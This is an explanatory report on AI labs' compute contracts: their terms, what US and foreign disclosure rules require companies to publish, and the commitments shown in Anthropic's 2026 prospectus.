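# Private AI compute agreements: what is disclosed and how far the terms can be verified

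## What a compute agreement contains and who needs to know its terms

Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train and run AI models. Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Google owns much of the compute it uses, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from cloud companies, chip companies and data-centre owners. A compute agreement is any contract through which a lab obtains compute, and the supplier is the company on the other side of the contract.

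*OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a tally by the small stock-news site AIStockWire, put all signed compute contracts at $1.57 trillion on 14 November 2026. The tally counts every contract at face value, so the total combines money that labs must pay with money they may never spend. Nobody can separate the two without seeing the terms, and labs and suppliers publish few of their contracts.

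### Why labs commit years ahead

A lab that runs short of compute usually cannot buy more next month. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that it takes a year or two to build or reserve a data centre, so a lab has to choose its capacity for 2027 well before it knows that year's revenue. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. Amodei said that if he had assumed this growth would continue and ordered $1 trillion a year of compute for the end of 2027, the company would have gone bankrupt even with revenue of $800 billion.

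He gave a simplified example of how the bet works. A lab pays $100 billion a year for compute. It uses half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half to train new models, which leaves a profit of $50 billion. His example can be extended to a case where customers pay only $90 billion. The lab still owes $100 billion because it signed for the capacity in advance, so it loses $10 billion, though it has spare chips for training.

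Ordering too little compute is also risky. According to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, demand for Anthropic's products surprised the company in 2026, and it scrambled to find capacity. Suppliers also want early commitments because they pay for buildings and chips before they collect any rent.

### Four kinds of agreement

Under a cloud service agreement, the supplier provides and runs everything from the building to the chips, and the lab pays for capacity. Anthropic buys compute this way from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and since May 2026 has also bought it from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

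In a chip lease, the lab rents hardware for a fixed term and has to arrange a place to run it. For example, an Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from the chip company Broadcom for a quarterly fee, according to contracts examined in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

A data-centre lease covers the building, power supply and cooling, and the tenant brings the chips. A lab that wants to depend less on cloud companies needs its own sites, and it can lease one instead of building it. In practice, leasing a data centre and renting compute can be hard to tell apart. In the Anthropic Direct programme, partners find the land, power and buildings and manage the data centres, and Anthropic leases the compute it needs from them.

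Dedicated power means a contract with a generator or utility to supply electricity to a particular site. A lab signs one only if it runs the site or has promised the landlord that it will supply the power. If the lab rents a cloud service, the supplier buys the electricity, and the power contract may not name the lab.

Several contracts can cover the same chips, so adding up the contracts counts those chips more than once. Microsoft, for instance, rents some of its capacity from other companies, and it told investors in late October 2026 that part of this rented capacity was running late (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

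### The terms that decide what a lab owes

Most of the real examples below come from Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company publishes before it sells shares to the public. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) goes through Anthropic's compute contracts supplier by supplier.

- Price. A contract may set it per hour of chip use, per unit of installed capacity or as a flat monthly fee. Outsiders seldom see it. Anthropic blacked out the prices per pod (a block of linked chips) in the contracts it published, Rijo found.
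- Capacity. This is the number of chips, or the electrical power they draw, in megawatts or gigawatts. A gigawatt is a thousand megawatts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor.
- Delivery dates. Payment usually starts when the supplier hands over working machines, often in instalments. Anthropic's bill from SpaceX reaches its full level of about $3.1 billion a month only once all the capacity has arrived, which Anthropic expected in December 2026.
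- Minimum commitment. The lab must pay this amount whether or not it uses the capacity; another name for it is take-or-pay. If Anthropic spends less than its minimum with Google or Amazon, it pays the difference, with some adjustments and exceptions.
- Spending ceiling. This is the most a contract could cost if it runs its full term. Announcements usually put "up to" in front of it.
- Length. Anthropic's agreements run for anything from one to 20 years, Forlini reported.
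- Cancellation rights. Anthropic can leave its Amazon and Google agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to put that right. With Microsoft it can also cancel capacity that Microsoft never delivered. With SpaceX, either side can leave on 90 days' notice once an initial period is over.
- Conditions. Some obligations depend on later events. What Anthropic will pay for a further batch of Google's own AI chips between 2028 and 2031 varies with the price, with how much capacity arrives and with how Anthropic can deploy it.
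- Exclusivity. A lab may promise to buy from one supplier only, or a supplier may promise a whole site to one lab. Anthropic runs its work on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so no single supplier can hold exclusive rights to all of its business.
- Supplier financing. The supplier lends the lab money or buys its shares, and the lab spends heavily on that supplier's compute. Amazon, for example, has promised Anthropic up to $15 billion in steps of $5 billion, each of which becomes available when Anthropic reaches a capacity milestone.

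Financing can also let a company pay a debt after it falls due. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of its rent from Anthropic in notes, which are promises to pay later. Anthropic can issue a note instead of paying cash when each quarter's rent is due. Interest is normally 9% a year, and Broadcom adds it to the debt each quarter. At that rate, a $100 million rent payment made with a note grows to about $131 million after three years. Anthropic's cash payments in the early years can therefore be much smaller than the rent due under the lease.

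A hypothetical contract shows how the terms interact. A lab and a supplier announce a deal for "up to $10 billion over five years". The lab commits to spending at least $4 billion and may cancel after year two. The full capacity costs $2 billion a year.

| What the lab does | Bill for use | Shortfall payment | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all the capacity for five years | $10.0bn | none | $10.0bn |
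| Uses half for five years | $5.0bn | none | $5.0bn |
| Uses a quarter for five years | $2.5bn | $1.5bn | $4.0bn |
| Uses all of it, cancels after year two | $4.0bn | none | $4.0bn |
| Uses a quarter, cancels after year two | $1.0bn | $0 to $3.0bn | $1.0bn to $4.0bn |

The range in the last row depends on how the contract treats the minimum after cancellation. If the full $4 billion still applies, the lab pays another $3 billion when it leaves. If the minimum accrues evenly at $0.8 billion a year, the lab owes $1.6 billion for two years and pays another $0.6 billion. If cancellation ends the minimum, the lab pays nothing more. The same press release could describe all three contracts, so a reader who knows the headline figure, the minimum and the exit date still cannot tell how much of the $10 billion the lab is committed to paying.

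If the supplier delivers the capacity a year late and the end date doesn't change, the most the lab can spend drops to $8 billion. The lab may also have the right to cancel any capacity not yet delivered.

Experienced reporters also combine minimums and maximums. Kahn (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic had pledged "at least $389.9 billion" to Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI subsidiary. That total matches the sum of the amounts in Zinner's account of the same prospectus, which are three minimums totaling $269.4 billion and a $120.5 billion maximum for the SpaceX agreements, which either side can end in 2027. "At least" is accurate only for the three minimums and whatever falls due to SpaceX before either side can exit. Kahn did add that much, rather than all, of Anthropic's cloud commitment falls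 due regardless of use.

### Who wants to know, and for what decision

Investors want to know how much a slowdown in sales would hurt a lab. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay by use, Kahn reported, and many customers can cut back or leave at little or no notice. Anthropic cannot do the same with its largest suppliers. To estimate the effect of a bad year, an investor needs to know the minimum commitments and exit dates in those agreements, while the maximums are little help. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* calls the agreements' terms and durations "central to any valuation exercise".

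Lenders look at the same clauses from the supplier's side, because the lab's rent repays the loan. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, on an investment firm's site, mentioned a reported chip lease of about $36 billion that was in syndication, meaning arrangers were offering lenders shares of the financing. Before taking a share, a bank would want to know when Anthropic could stop paying.

A competition authority's concern is that suppliers could control the AI company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell compute to Anthropic, own part of the company, buy its models and compete with it. Forlini reported that Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers could put their own compute needs first and could learn about its plans from its orders. An authority deciding whether such a deal harms competition would look at exclusivity, financing and who gets capacity first in a shortage. Zinner found that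 Anthropic's agreements cap Amazon's ownership at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, but each investor can waive its own cap.

Grid planners need to know how many megawatts a data centre will draw, where and when, and how firm each of those details is. Amodei estimated in the Patel interview that the industry would build 10 to 15 gigawatts of compute in 2026 and roughly three times as much the year after. OpenAI alone announced partnerships for more than 30 gigawatts in 2025, according to the news site The Decoder, which said much about those deals was unclear. If planners build power lines for capacity that a lab later cancels, other customers may have to pay for them, but if planners discount the announcements too heavily, finished data centres may lack power.

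Policy researchers use compute to forecast what AI models will be able to do. They rely on what Amodei, speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the scaling hypothesis, which holds that with more computation and data, fairly simple training methods produce models that get better at all kinds of cognitive tasks. A researcher who has only a dollar figure can roughly convert it to power capacity using Amodei's estimate, which he said he was working out in his head, that a gigawatt costs $10 billion to $15 billion a year. At that price, the lab in the invented contract would get about 130 to 200 megawatts at full use, but only about 50 to 80 if it takes only its minimum. Even a firm figure sets only an upper limit on training because, as Amodei explained, a lab first decides how much compute to buy, and customer demand then determines how much of it is left for research.

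### Which labs publish accounts

A company with shares on a US stock market must publish regular accounts. This applies to Anthropic and to SpaceX, which owns xAI. Both trade on Nasdaq (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*; Popa, 2026, *SpaceX rings the bell on its record Nasdaq debut*).

| Lab | Company that publishes accounts | Status in early December 2026 |
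|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Anthropic | Listed since 18 November 2026; prospectus public since 26 October |
| xAI | SpaceX | Listed since 12 June 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Listed since 2004 |
| Meta | Meta | Listed since 2012 |
| OpenAI | None | Unlisted; confidential draft prospectus only |

A listed company reports for its whole group, so a contract that would dominate an AI lab's own accounts can be minor in those of its parent or supplier. In its 2026 filings, Alphabet describes the customer in one very large cloud contract only as "a private company". Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, matched the contract to Anthropic by comparing the two companies' filings.

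OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus and had "not decided on timing yet", according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, can read the draft, but the public can't. In early November OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he expected the company to be ready for a listing in 2027, Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*. On 1 December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) gave the first half of 2027 as the expected date. OpenAI's draft has now been confidential for about six months. Anthropic announced its own confidential draft on 1 June and published its *Form S-1* (2026) less than five months later, on 26 October.

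Even with a public prospectus, people can disagree about how much a company has committed to spend. On the day Anthropic's prospectus came out, Forlini put the company's total commitments at up to $567 billion, while Kahn, in the same magazine, put them at up to $750 billion, partly because Kahn counted chip leases that Forlini left out. For most of the contract value that AIStockWire attributes to OpenAI, no cancellation terms have been disclosed. Which of the ten terms can an outsider find, and with what confidence?

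## What companies must publish and what they may leave out

US securities law covers compute agreements only through general disclosure rules for companies with listed shares, and most of those rules apply only if the contract is material. Under the Supreme Court's test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Each company first applies that test to itself, so a contract can be material to the lab but not to the supplier, or vice versa.

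### Current reports

A listed company reports certain events to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on *Form 8-K*, normally within four business days. Item 1.01 covers a new "material definitive agreement", meaning one that gives the company important, enforceable rights or obligations, even if they depend on conditions. The company must give the date, name the parties, mention any other material relationship between them and briefly describe the material terms. It must also report any material amendment.

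Such a report on a compute agreement should at least name the other party and describe the main obligations, which often means the length, capacity and total price. It can omit unit prices and delivery schedules, because the company only has to describe the terms it considers material and doesn't have to attach the contract.

A company can't avoid the rule by signing through a subsidiary. SEC guidance (2017) confirms that a subsidiary's agreement counts if it is material to the parent. In July 2026, for example, the data-centre owner TeraWulf reported in a Form 8-K a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts to Anthropic. The landlord was its subsidiary Raylan Data, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

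Item 1.01 doesn't apply to contracts made in the ordinary course of business, with some exceptions that also govern the filing of contracts as exhibits. Cloud companies ordinarily sell compute and labs ordinarily buy it, so both can initially take the position that they have nothing to report.

Item 2.03 of the same form requires a company to report a material lease obligation, including the amount and payment terms, and has no ordinary-course exemption for leases. The duty can begin when the company signs, even if the lease is subject to conditions. A listed lab may therefore have to publish the amount of a data centre lease within days, but not that of a cloud service contract of the same size.

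Item 1.02 of Form 8-K requires a company to report the early termination of a material agreement, including the date, the circumstances and any material penalty. The company does not have to report when the parties are only discussing termination or when a contract expires on schedule. If no Form 8-K has appeared, an outsider can infer that neither party has formally terminated a reportable contract, but not that the parties expect to continue it.

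### Contracts filed as exhibits

The contract itself is more useful than a summary, and Item 601(b)(10) of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook for disclosures outside the financial statements, governs when a company must publish it. The SEC's *Subpart 229.600 — Exhibits* requires a company to file every material contract made outside the ordinary course of business if any part of it remains to be performed. A company filing for the first time must also include such contracts from the previous two years, even if the parties have completed them.

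A company files the contract after the Form 8-K, with its quarterly or annual report for the period in which the contract was signed or took effect. A large company that signs on 1 July can wait to file the contract until its third-quarter report, due around 9 November.

If a contract is of a kind that ordinarily accompanies the company's business, the company can keep it private unless one of four exceptions applies:

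- The other party is a director, an officer, an underwriter or a shareholder named in the filing. Purchases of current assets at a market price don't count.
- The company's business is "substantially dependent" on the contract. The rule's examples include a contract to sell the major part of the company's output or to buy the major part of its supplies.
- The company is buying or selling property, plant or equipment for more than 15% of its fixed assets.
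- The contract is a material lease of property that the filing describes.

Even then, the company can withhold a contract that is immaterial in amount or significance.

The shareholder exception matters to frontier labs because their suppliers often invest in them. If a cloud company owns enough of a lab to be named in the lab's prospectus, the lab may have to file its ordinary cloud contract with that company. The 15% exception covers large chip purchases. For a company with $20 billion of fixed assets, that means any chip order above $3 billion. The exception wouldn't apply to renting the same chips as a cloud service, because that isn't a purchase of equipment.

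The rule sets no percentage for "substantially dependent". A lab that buys 80% of its compute from one supplier would find it hard to deny dependence. A lab that buys 25% from each of four suppliers can argue that no single contract supplies the major part of its needs, although it couldn't operate if it lost two of the suppliers. The rule applies contract by contract, so spreading purchases across suppliers can reduce what a lab has to publish.

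SpaceX's listing is an example of this argument. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, quotes a letter of 29 May 2026 in which SEC staff cited Item 601(b)(10) and asked SpaceX "what consideration you gave to filing this agreement" with Anthropic. At the full rate, the agreement was then worth $15 billion a year, about 80% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion. SpaceX argued that it need not file the agreement because either side could leave on 90 days' notice, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

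That argument has some merit, since a company would be unwise to build its business around a contract it could lose in three months. But the rule has no exemption for contracts with short notice periods, and a business can depend heavily on income it might lose. The staff evidently thought the point needed an answer, but their question doesn't show that they thought SpaceX had broken the rule.

Because the contract stayed private, investors had to rely on the summary in SpaceX's prospectus. On 20 May, Willison (2026) copied a passage from it which said that either party could terminate "upon 90 days' notice". Eight days later, Elon Musk described the deal on X as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice after that. SpaceX then amended the prospectus to say that the right to give notice began "after the initial three-month period", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal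 Is Short-Term*.

At the full fee of $1.25 billion a month, the original wording committed Anthropic to a minimum of about $3.75 billion from signing. Adding the missing phrase doubled that to about $7.5 billion. Both amounts are somewhat too high because Anthropic paid less in May and June. Campbell argued in *Elon Musk's Very Loud IPO Quiet Period* that SpaceX should have included such details from the start. Cancellation terms reported in a summary are best treated as provisional until the clause itself is available.

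### Redaction and who checks it

Item 601(b)(10)(iv) lets a company redact parts of a contract it files if the information is not material and the company customarily and actually treats it as private or confidential. The company marks each redaction with brackets and puts a notice on the first page.

Companies don't need the SEC's approval before redacting a contract they file. Until 2 April 2019, they had to submit a request for confidential treatment with the redacted contract, but a new procedure removed that step (Arnold & Porter, 2019). SEC staff can still challenge the redactions later. They can demand the full contract and the company's reasons for redacting it, and can make the company restore text if those reasons are inadequate.

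According to Skadden (2024), SEC staff comments will probably focus on whether the omitted information is material and whether the company keeps it confidential. The law firm advises companies to request confidential treatment for the full contract while the staff have it, and to ask them to return or destroy it afterward. An outsider who asks the SEC for the full contract is therefore unlikely to get it.

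SEC staff generally review every prospectus for a first listing, but they review an established company's reports only periodically, with a legal minimum of once every three years. They are therefore more likely to have questioned redactions in a lab's prospectus than in a supplier's quarterly report.

Companies often redact the unit price, as in Anthropic's exhibits. A company can argue that investors don't need the price per chip if they know the total commitment. That may be right, but a researcher needs the price per chip to convert dollars into chips. The legal test is whether information matters to an investor, so what a grid planner or a competition economist would want to know doesn't count.

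Companies can also omit schedules, the attachments at the end of a contract, unless they contain material information that isn't published elsewhere. The exhibit must list what the omitted schedules cover. In compute agreements, capacity and delivery dates are often in schedules or separate order forms, so a published contract with few redactions can still lack them. If several contracts are nearly identical, the company can file one with a list of the material differences.

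### Backlog

Accounting rules produce totals instead of descriptions of single contracts. Under US standards, a supplier must report its "remaining performance obligations" (usually called backlog), which are the contracted revenue it hasn't yet earned, and indicate when it expects to earn it.

A supplier's backlog includes firm commitments but not optional purchases. Suppose a lab signs a cloud contract for "up to $10 billion" with a $4 billion minimum that it can't cancel. The supplier would normally add about $4 billion to its backlog. A jump in backlog can therefore be better evidence of a commitment than the press release, if the contract is large enough to stand out.

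The standards also let suppliers leave some contracts out:

- Contracts with an original expected length of one year or less.
- Contracts under which the supplier bills for each unit as it delivers it, at a price that matches the value delivered. Pay-as-you-go cloud use usually qualifies.
- Some variable fees, such as charges for use above a minimum.

A supplier that uses these exemptions has to say so. Cancellation rights can also reduce reported backlog. If either side can leave on 90 days' notice without a substantial penalty, accountants generally treat the contract as lasting only for the notice period. A contract advertised at $15 billion a year might then add $3.75 billion to backlog, or nothing if the supplier uses the one-year exemption.

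Backlog doesn't reveal the customer, the price or the length of any one contract. Leases fall under a separate accounting standard, so a data-centre owner that rents out buildings reports the rent it expects in a lease note, not in backlog. A reader who looks only at backlog may miss the owner's main contract with a lab.

### Purchase obligations

The lab's own accounts show the commitment from the buyer's side. US standards have a specific note for unconditional purchase obligations, but it covers only contracts that the buyer can't readily cancel, that have more than a year left and that helped the supplier finance the facilities it will use to fulfil them. If the obligation isn't already on the balance sheet, the buyer discloses the fixed amount in total and, where it can, for each of the next five years.

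Item 303 of Regulation S-K, which governs management's discussion of the company's finances, imposes a broader duty. The company must describe its material cash needs under known contracts, including the type of obligation and the period. Until 2021 the SEC also required a standard table of contractual obligations. Many companies still publish a similar table, but they have more freedom to choose which contracts to include and how to group them.

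These disclosures are the best public source for minimum commitments, and the yearly figures show when cash is due. They don't have to name suppliers, and their totals may omit variable charges and contracts that the lab can cancel, or list them separately. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found $213.8 billion of conditional or terminable arrangements outside the main table in Anthropic's amended prospectus. Using only the table may understate what the lab expects to spend, but adding the conditional contracts overstates what it must pay.

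### Leases not yet commenced

A lab records a lease on its balance sheet when the landlord hands over the asset, which for a data centre may be years after signing. Until then, the lab must disclose the lease in a note if it creates significant rights and obligations. These notes commonly give the total rent, the range of lease lengths and the expected start dates, but the standard doesn't prescribe an exact format.

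The note shows large commitments early but normally groups many sites and landlords together. It may also leave out payments that vary with use, such as electricity.

The reported amount of a lease can shrink when the lease begins, even if the rent stays the same. Before then, companies usually report the full sum of the payments in a note to their accounts. Once the lease begins, they put the liability on the balance sheet at present value, which discounts later payments. A ten-year lease at $2 billion a year is $20 billion in the note but, at a 7% discount rate, about $14 billion on the balance sheet.

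A contract usually contains a lease if the lab controls the use of particular machines for a set period. It is more likely to be a service if the supplier can in practice swap the machines for others whenever that suits it. So two labs can rent similar chips at similar prices and report them in different notes to their financial statements.

### Customers above 10% of revenue

A listed company must disclose in its annual accounts when one customer provides at least 10% of its revenue, along with the amount and the business segments involved, but it doesn't have to name the customer. A separate SEC rule requires companies to describe any material dependence on particular customers, and they sometimes name one as a result.

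The requirement to disclose a major customer's share of revenue is one of the few rules that produces a payment figure. If a supplier reports $5 billion of revenue and 40% came from one customer, that customer accounted for $2 billion. The figure includes only revenue the supplier has earned, so it leaves out a large contract signed in December for delivery the following year.

A company may name a customer in one document and not in another. Cape Fear Advisors found that Broadcom wrote only "a customer" in a filing about a chip-financing guarantee but named Anthropic in the press release. An outsider should check both kinds of document before concluding that a customer's identity is secret.

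### The same contract at two suppliers

Suppose a lab signs a five-year cloud service contract on 1 July. It will pay $2 billion a year, $10 billion in total, and can't cancel. The supplier could be a company with $4 billion of annual revenue or one with $400 billion, not counting this contract. Neither company has any other business with the lab.

| | Supplier with $4bn revenue | Supplier with $400bn revenue |
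|---|---|---|
| Contract's share of revenue once it is running | 33% | 0.5% |
| Form 8-K | Probably, within four business days, naming the lab | Almost certainly none |
| Contract filed as an exhibit | Probably, by early November, with prices blacked out | Almost certainly not |
| Backlog | Rises by $10bn, probably an obvious jump | Rises by $10bn within a much larger total |
| Customer note | Gives the lab's share or amount, but not necessarily its name | Gives nothing |

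The smaller supplier's obligation is only probable because a third of revenue isn't literally "the major part" of its sales. Its lawyers could argue that it sells compute every day and would survive losing this customer. But most investors would consider a $10 billion contract important to a company of that size, and SEC staff would have good grounds to ask about it.

At the larger supplier, the lab would have to spend more than $40 billion a year for the 10% rule to apply. If the supplier already had a backlog of $400 billion, the contract would increase it by 2.5%, an increase that other contracts signed or completed in the same quarter could easily hide.

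If either side could cancel on 90 days' notice, the smaller supplier might still have to report the contract on Form 8-K, but its backlog might rise by only $0.5 billion or not at all. An outsider who compared a $10 billion announcement with that backlog might wrongly suspect the supplier of inventing the deal.

If the lab is unlisted and buys from the larger supplier, neither party may have to disclose that the contract exists. The public knows about some of the industry's largest contracts only because someone voluntarily announced or leaked them.

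### Private companies and confidential drafts

Companies must publish information if they sell shares to the public or have a large number of shareholders. A US company generally has to register with the SEC once it has more than $10 million in assets and a class of shares with either 2,000 holders of record or 500 who aren't accredited investors. Accredited investors are people and institutions with enough wealth or expertise to buy private shares. Employees who received their shares as pay don't count toward the shareholder limits, and a lab can stay below those limits while raising tens of billions of dollars from a limited number of funds and companies.

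A privately held AI lab still can't lie to the people who buy its shares, because the law against securities fraud applies to private sales too. But it can show investors its compute contracts under a confidentiality agreement and publish nothing. Outsiders are then left with other companies' filings. Cape Fear Advisors counted 999 SEC filings made between 1 January and 17 July 2026 that named Anthropic. Most came from investment funds, and none came from Anthropic itself.

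Anthropic and OpenAI both used the procedure that lets private companies submit a draft prospectus to the SEC confidentially. Anthropic's public notice about its draft disclosed no share count, price or contract. OpenAI explained its own announcement by saying, "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it" (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*).

A company that goes ahead with a listing must publish the prospectus and its earlier drafts at least 15 days before it starts formal presentations to investors. Confidential review therefore delays disclosure, but a company that abandons the listing may never publish anything. Details of a draft can also leak before publication. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, described Anthropic's compute bill on 21 October, five days before outsiders could check the figures against the published filing.

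The SEC's questions appear later still, because its letters stay confidential until at least 20 business days after the prospectus takes effect. SpaceX submitted its draft on 30 March 2026 and listed on 12 June, but the SEC released the letters on 13 July (Usvyatsky and McKenna, 2026, *Post-mortem*). Investors who bought at the listing could not have known that SEC staff had questioned SpaceX's decision not to file the Anthropic agreement. Anthropic listed on 18 November, so under the same rule the SEC's letters to it should not appear before mid-December 2026.

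Between its public filing and its listing, a company can disclose new contracts in an amended prospectus or a "free writing prospectus", a supplementary document filed during an offering. SpaceX used a free writing prospectus on 5 June 2026 to disclose a compute contract with Google on the day it signed, so a search of Forms 8-K alone would have missed the disclosure.

### The UK, the EU and Hong Kong

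British and EU rules rely less on publishing contracts. A listed company must announce "inside information" as soon as possible. This is precise, unpublished information likely to affect its share price significantly. The company can delay the announcement if it has a legitimate reason, doesn't mislead the public and keeps the information secret. A compute agreement that transformed a small supplier's business would usually qualify as inside information. Prospectuses typically summarise material contracts made outside the ordinary course of business in the previous two years, and explain any important dependence on commercial contracts. The company doesn't generally have to publish the contracts themselves.

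Private companies reveal more in Europe than in the United States. Limited companies in the UK and the EU generally have to file accounts in a public register, though small ones file less detail. A US lab's British or Irish subsidiary may therefore publish accounts even if its parent publishes none, but the subsidiary's accounts won't show contracts that the parent signed.

In Hong Kong, a listed company must also announce certain transactions when they reach 5% of measures such as its assets or market value, and it needs shareholder approval for larger ones, usually from 25%. Ordinary revenue transactions are exempt, much as in the United States. But annual reports must normally give the share of purchases that comes from the largest supplier and from the five largest together. These figures can show how concentrated a lab's purchasing is even when the suppliers aren't named. US law has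 no equivalent percentage rule for suppliers.

Companies in all three places commonly use international accounting standards. These have similar rules on backlog, future leases and customers that account for more than 10% of revenue, and they don't require companies to name the customer either.

### Rule changes in 2026

The SEC proposed several reductions in disclosure during 2026, but there is no sign that it had changed Item 1.01 or Item 601(b)(10) by early December. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, announced a review of all of Regulation S-K on 13 January. Taft's *SEC Releases Statement on Reforming Regulation S-K Disclosure Requirements* (2026) describes the review as an effort to cut immaterial disclosure. Atkins's *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* invited comments until 13 April. The review could affect the exhibit rule, Item 601(b)(10), because it is part of Regulation S-K.

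Later proposals dealt with narrower subjects. On 19 May, the SEC published a proposal on the categories that determine how much a company must report. The SEC called it the biggest overhaul of public company reporting in two decades, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Morrison & Foerster Discuss SEC Proposal Scaling Back Executive Compensation Disclosure* (2026). A 13 November proposal covered executive pay, and Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) stressed that the existing rules remained in force.

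On 5 May the SEC made the proposal most likely to affect compute agreements. It would let companies replace their three quarterly reports with one half-year report, due 40 or 45 days after the period ends, according to RegAlert's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026). It was still a proposal on 24 November, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) criticised the SEC for overstating the benefits and understating the harms.

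If the SEC adopts the proposed half-year reporting schedule, companies that choose it would update their backlog and purchase obligations twice a year instead of four times. A large supplier that signs a material contract in January now has to file it by about 10 May. If contracts were filed with the half-year report instead, the deadline would move to about 9 August. Four-day reports on Form 8-K would still cover qualifying contracts, but a contract that shows up only as a rise in backlog would appear three months later than it does now.

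## Read the lab's own filing where there is one

Anthropic is the only frontier lab that rents most of its compute and publishes its own accounts, so its prospectus is the fullest public record of what a lab owes under compute agreements. The prospectus has more than 330 pages before the accounts begin. A reader interested only in compute needs the business description, the risk factors, the commitments table, the notes to the accounts and the exhibits.

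### Choosing a version

Anthropic published five versions of its filing in under four weeks. The first, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), came out on 26 October with accounts to 30 June and a warning on the cover that the information was incomplete and could change. On 2 November, Anthropic replaced the accounts with ones to 30 September and raised its minimum commitment to Google from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). It amended the filing again on 10 November, and once more on 17 November with Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It published the final prospectus on 19 November.

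Both Google figures are therefore genuine, and an article that gives the lower one may just have been published a week earlier. Journalists wrote most published accounts of Anthropic's contracts within hours or days of a filing, so those accounts rely on the October or early November versions.

The last version carries the most legal weight. Anthropic (2026) announced that the SEC had declared the filing effective on 18 November. Investors can sue over a material misstatement in a filing as it stood on its effective date, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Anthropic therefore had a strong reason to get the numbers right. But the SEC doesn't vouch for the figures in a prospectus, and auditors had examined Anthropic's accounts only up to the end of 2025, so the 2026 figures are unaudited.

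### Business description

Anthropic uses this part to explain how it buys compute. It manages chips from four companies as "a single, fungible pool", according to Rijo's *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (2026). This means it treats the chips as interchangeable and can move work from one supplier to another. But it can do that only if it has spare capacity elsewhere, and Anthropic also told investors that customer demand exceeds the compute it has.

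Anthropic arranges compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) explains that in the Anthropic Direct programme, the company reserves the building first and commits to most of the chips later. The first such site opened in 2026, and Anthropic named Fluidstack as a company that develops and operates data centres for it. A newly signed building lease may therefore be only the first part of a site's cost, with a larger chip contract to follow.

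The business description also covers fees that are easy to confuse with compute costs. Anthropic pays these fees to Amazon, Google and Microsoft when customers buy its Claude models through their cloud platforms. Rijo found that they apply to nearly half of Anthropic's sales. Anthropic's total payments to Amazon therefore include both compute costs and selling costs.

### Risk factors

Lawyers write risk factors partly to protect the company from lawsuits, so they include almost anything that could go wrong and seldom estimate how likely it is. For example, Anthropic warned that its ability to meet its commitments depends on growth in its customers and revenue, which would be true of almost any company with large fixed costs.

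Changes between versions are more informative. On 2 November Anthropic added a warning that some of its suppliers depend on outside finance to buy chips and build capacity. If that finance became scarcer or more expensive, the capacity in Anthropic's contracts could be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". Cape Fear Advisors pointed to specific terms in the same amendment that involve this risk:

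- Nscale, a company that builds AI data centres, has promised only its best efforts to obtain financing.
- Lambda, which rents out AI chips, has to secure a lease on a building. If it doesn't, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda ends.
- Anthropic's commitment to AMD depends on terms that the two companies have yet to satisfy, including pricing and financing.

If one of these contracts fell through, Anthropic would owe less money but would also have less compute. An investor worried about Anthropic's debts might welcome that, while a researcher forecasting its next models would have to lower the forecast.

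### The commitments table and the three cloud minimums

Anthropic left the table of its purchase commitments by year blank in its October filing and filled it in on 2 November. The October filing did include totals. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's fixed and minimum commitments to suppliers stood at $54.6 billion. By 30 June 2026 they had reached about $265.6 billion. The Amazon contract, signed in April, could account for about half of the increase.

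Sean and Zinner set out the terms of the three main cloud contracts. The yearly averages come from Sean, who assumes that payments are spread evenly.

| Supplier | Signed | Minimum commitment | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | March 2026, amended up to October | $121.3bn ($114.5bn in the first version) | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5bn |
| Amazon | April 2026 | $110.0bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0bn |
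| Microsoft | November 2025 | $44.9bn | November 2026 to May or June 2033 | $6.7bn |
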